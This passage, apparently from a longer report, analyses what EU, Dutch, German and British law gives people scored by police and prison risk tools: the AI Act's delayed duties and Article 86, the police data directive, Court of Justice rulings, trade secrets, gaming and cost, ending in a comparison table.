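These duties were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but in July the EU postponed them to 2 December 2027. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) attributes the postponement to delays in technical standards and national supervision, which had made compliance more burdensome than legislators expected. National authorities will supervise the police systems. These systems fall outside the powers of the EU's central AI Office, according to *Digital Omnibus on Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a summary by the Slovenian regulator AKOS.

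### Whether the right to an explanation is postponed too

Article 86 of the EU AI Act lets a person ask whoever used a high-risk system to explain a decision based on its output. The decision must have legal effects or affect them in a similarly significant way, and they must believe it harms their health, safety or fundamental rights.

Article 86 of the EU AI Act still applies from 2 August 2026, the Act's general starting date. The amendment delays only the first three sections of Chapter III, and Article 86 is in a later chapter. Future of Privacy Forum's *EU AI Act Implementation Timeline* (2026) confirms that the amendment left the general date unchanged.

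The right to an explanation in Article 86 may not yet help anyone. It covers only a "high-risk AI system listed in Annex III", the Act's list of sensitive uses. The rule that makes systems on the list high-risk is in the first section of Chapter III, which does not apply until 2 December 2027. On a strict reading, no police tool is legally high-risk before then, so Article 86 does not yet cover any of them. A prisoner could answer that the list is already in force and that legislators chose not to delay the right. The strict reading fits the wording better, because an entry on the list has no legal effect without the rule that refers to it, but only a court can settle the question.

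Prisoners scored by older tools may have to wait even longer. The Act applies to a high-risk system already in use on the starting date only if its design later changes significantly, but Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) notes that systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 regardless. That generally makes 2030 the final deadline for police tools, though the ban already applies.

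In Catalonia, for example, the prison service could have until August 2030 to comply if RisCanvi counts as an AI system and the service keeps its present formula. If it switches to a new model in 2028, it will probably have to comply at once. The rule could give the service a reason to keep a formula that missed 84 per cent of reoffenders in Singh and Castillo's test. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026) explains that a supplier may keep a design on the market if it was lawfully there before the deadline and does not change.

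When the right applies, the person will be able to ask what part the tool played in the decision and what the decision was mainly based on. Suppose a parole board told a prisoner that it had considered his high score, his disciplinary record and his lack of housing. That explanation might satisfy the article, but he would not learn how many points came from an answer he disputes. EU and national law can also restrict the right, and it does not apply where another EU law already provides the same right. It does not help residents of an area marked on a patrol map, because the map alone is not a decision about them.

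### Police data law and the Court of Justice

When EU police process personal data to prevent or investigate crime, they follow the national laws that implement a 2016 directive on police data, not the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR). The directive already lets people ask to see their data and have mistakes corrected. Police may delay or refuse access if it would obstruct an investigation or endanger security, and people can then ask the data protection authority to check on their behalf. Unlike the GDPR, the directive does not list the logic of an automated decision among the information people can request.

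Article 11 of the EU's Law Enforcement Directive forbids decisions based solely on automated processing that significantly harm someone, unless a law permits them and provides at least for human intervention. The directive's preamble mentions an explanation of such decisions, but a preamble doesn't create a right by itself. A parole board that reads a score and then votes can argue that its decision was not solely automated. The EU's Court of Justice made this argument harder in 2023 in SCHUFA, a case about credit scores under the GDPR. It held that a score can itself be an automated decision, even if another organisation takes the final one, when that organisation draws strongly on the score. Article 11 is similar enough to the GDPR rule that the reasoning could extend to risk scores that officials nearly always follow.

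The EU Court of Justice issued its strongest ruling on opaque models in *Ligue des droits humains ASBL v Conseil des ministres* (C-817/19, 2022), a case about a directive under which authorities screen air passenger records for signs of terrorism and serious crime. The Court prohibited self-learning systems that can change the assessment process, including the criteria and their weights, without human intervention or review, according to the legal journal Verfassungsblog (2023). Rotenberg (2022) quotes the Court's reason, which was that with opaque technology "it might be impossible to understand the reason why" a program flagged someone. Verfassungsblog adds that the Court connected this to the right to an effective remedy, since passengers cannot properly challenge a match if nobody can explain it.

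The judgment also requires that a passenger be able to understand how the criteria and the program work, so that he can decide whether to go to court, though he need not see the criteria at that stage. If he does go to court, the judge must be able to examine the criteria and how the program operates, and so must the passenger, unless state security is at risk. These requirements come closer to what Rodríguez needed than Article 86 does.

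The ruling binds the police units that screen passengers. Even for passenger screening, the scope of the prohibition is debatable, according to the journal. The ruling does not directly ban a random forest that forecasts burglary, and it does not clearly rule out a complex model that engineers retrain and review before each release. But the right to an effective remedy applies whenever police act under EU law, including the police data directive, so a defendant outside passenger screening could use the same argument against an unexplainable score.

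A later case describes a good explanation in more detail but does not bind police in their crime-prediction work. In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (C-203/22, 2025), the Court of Justice of the European Union considered the case of a customer who was refused a mobile phone contract after an automated credit check. According to datenschutz-notizen's *ECJ judgement on credit scoring*, she had a right to learn, in a form she could understand, the procedure and principles that the company had actually applied to her data. A complicated formula would not be enough. The Court suggested that the company might tell her how much the result would have changed with different data, which is a counterfactual explanation.

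This right to an explanation comes from the GDPR, so a phone customer in Vienna can demand a fuller explanation of her credit score than the police data directive gives a man whom officers visit because of his risk score. A national court could apply the same reasoning to police, but the judgment does not require them to give such an explanation when they score someone to prevent crime.

Ordinary oversight can still catch a bad tool. According to the Future of Privacy Forum, the Dutch justice ministry told the probation service to correct OxRec, which predicts reoffending, or stop using it. An investigation had found that OxRec misjudged the risk in a quarter of cases, relied on outdated data, breached privacy law and risked discrimination. The service had been using it about 44,000 times a year. Researchers had published OxRec's formula years earlier, but that alone did not prevent these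 problems.

### Judgments in the Netherlands and Germany

In 2020 a court in The Hague stopped SyRI, a Dutch government system that linked records from different agencies to find people likely to commit benefit, tax or labour fraud. The court relied on the right to private life in the European Convention on Human Rights, which also binds police, although SyRI was not a police tool. The government had kept the risk model and its indicators secret and did not automatically tell people that SyRI had flagged them. The government told the court that the system did not use self-learning methods, but the judges said they could not check this.

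The court accepted that the state may use new technology to fight fraud, but it struck down the legislation because SyRI was not transparent or verifiable enough to justify intruding on so many people's privacy. A government defending such a system therefore needs to give judges more than assurances, although the judgment does not require that each person receive the calculation behind a score.

In 2023, Germany's Constitutional Court ruled against two state laws on police data analysis. Hesse used a Palantir platform that searched and linked police databases, and Hamburg had passed a law allowing similar analysis. The court held that both laws violated the right to control one's personal data because they let police analyse too much data by too many methods without a sufficiently serious threat. It voided Hamburg's law and gave Hesse until the end of September 2023 to replace its own.

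The court warned that the results of self-learning systems may become so hard to trace that the state loses control of them, and that complex software makes it harder for people to detect errors and go to court. It mainly requires legislatures to specify the data and methods police may use and to provide for supervision. This could keep a dangerous tool out of use, but it does not give a suspect an explanation of why the software linked him to a crime.

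### British principles and one firm duty

In 2023 the National Police Chiefs' Council, which represents senior British officers, adopted a covenant on the use of AI. Its principles include transparency, accountability and explainability. A force that follows the covenant should be able to explain what its tools produce. But the covenant is a promise by the police, and a person cannot use it in court to demand an explanation from a force that breaks it.

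The government's Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard calls for public bodies to publish a record of each tool's purpose, data and role in decisions, as the prison service has done for its violence estimator. The standard is compulsory for government departments but not for police forces, and as of 2025 police had published only two records. A resident who finds no record for his local force cannot tell whether it has no such tool or has not published a record of one.

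Equality law is stronger. Ed Bridges, a Cardiff resident, challenged South Wales Police over live facial recognition, and in 2020 the Court of Appeal found that the force had not done enough to check whether the software was biased by race or sex. The manufacturer had refused to reveal details of its training data for commercial reasons. The judges found this understandable but held that the police still had their own duty to investigate. The same duty applies when a force buys a risk score or a patrol map, but it requires the force to look for discrimination, not to explain a score to the person scored.

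### Trade secrets

Companies object that if they disclose how a product works, competitors can copy it, and nobody will pay to develop the next one. This objection is strongest against publishing full source code, but weak against showing people the facts recorded about them or recalculating their scores after a correction, because neither reveals how the product works.

Courts can also have a trade secret examined without making it public. In 2021 a New Jersey appeal court ordered the makers of a DNA analysis program to let the defence's experts inspect its source code under a confidentiality order. The Court of Justice took a similar approach in C-203/22. Data Protection Hub's *CJEU, judgment of 27 February 2025, C-203/22, Dun & Bradstreet Austria* explains that a company claiming a trade secret must give the information to the court or data protection authority, which weighs the company's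 interest against the customer's. When inspection is confidential, the defendant may have to trust an expert's account of evidence he cannot see.

A public body can avoid most of the secrecy problem by choosing a tool whose method is public. PATTERN and the Public Safety Assessment are public, and PredPol attracted customers even though its makers had published their method. Readable models are nearly as accurate as opaque ones on ordinary criminal records, so a court that buys a secret score is usually protecting a company's revenue for little gain in accuracy. A company's objection to disclosure deserves more weight if it can show that its secret model predicts much better, but it would have to allow an independent test to prove this.

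### Gaming by offenders

The Dutch government defended SyRI's secrecy partly by arguing that people would change their behaviour if they knew the indicators. As with the Border Patrol's flags, this argument is much stronger for tools used to detect concealed activity than for reoffending scores. It would be better to show the criteria behind such flags to an independent inspector than to the public.

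If police published this week's patrol map in advance, a burglar could choose a street outside the marked areas. Police could safely publish the list of inputs, the error rates and a map from several months ago. An old map might still help a burglar if the same areas appeared every week, but he could guess many of those from newspaper reports of burglaries. Police can also explain a particular stop once they have closed the case, because the directive's exception for investigations usually no longer applies.

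### Cost

Explanations take time that staff could spend on supervision or patrol. At 15 minutes each, explaining a week's 9,420 OASys assessments would take 2,355 hours, the work of about 64 full-time staff in a service with heavy caseloads.

Explaining scores costs much less if staff do it only for people who ask. If one person in twenty asked, the work would take about 118 hours a week, or three full-time staff, under the same assumption. Printing a points table on the back of the assessment would cost almost nothing, although staff might still have to help people who read poorly. Explanations could also save the expense of keeping someone in prison because of a typing error.

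Inspecting a model and its data costs more, and a small force may not employ anyone who can do it. Forces that use the same product could share an inspection. The AI Act partly allows this by letting a police force rely on an earlier fundamental rights assessment of a similar case. The data assessment has to be more local, because a tool that works well on one city's records may be used in another city where reporting rates are very different. Cost is a good reason to choose simple tools and share the checking, but a force that cannot afford to check a tool at all has not shown that it can use it responsibly.

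### The rules against four needs

The table compares what each rule provides when it applies. "Detecting feedback" means finding out whether earlier predictions have affected the records used to make later ones.

| Rule | Contesting a score | Checking the model | Checking the data | Detecting feedback |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Loomis*, Wisconsin | Own answers, but not the weights | No | No; only a warning about validation | No |
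| Idaho's pretrial law | Yes, including the calculation | Yes, by anyone | Yes, for data used to build and validate the tool | No specific duty, but records of use are open |
| Santa Cruz ordinance | No | Council must find scientific support | Council must find it will not perpetuate bias | No specific duty |
| AI Act, high-risk duties from December 2027 | No | By supervisors, with some information for police | Supplier must look for gaps and bias | Yes for high-risk systems that keep learning; patrol maps seem exempt |
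| AI Act, Article 86 | Partly: the tool's role and the main elements of the decision | No | No | No |
| EU police data directive | Partly: own data and corrections, with exceptions | No individual right | Own data only | No |
| C-817/19, passenger screening | Yes, in court, with a security exception | Yes, by the judge | No general right | Partly: no unreviewed changes to the criteria |
| C-203/22, credit scores | Yes, but does not bind police crime prediction | Only as far as the explanation requires | Own data only | No |
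| SyRI judgment, Netherlands | People need enough information to defend themselves | Judges must be able to verify it | Judges must be able to verify it | No |
| German Constitutional Court | No specific explanation | Legislature must limit methods and provide supervision | Legislature must limit the data used | No |
| British covenant and transparency standard | No enforceable right | Voluntary for police | Voluntary for police | No |
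| British equality duty | No | Force must investigate bias | Only as part of investigating bias | No specific duty |
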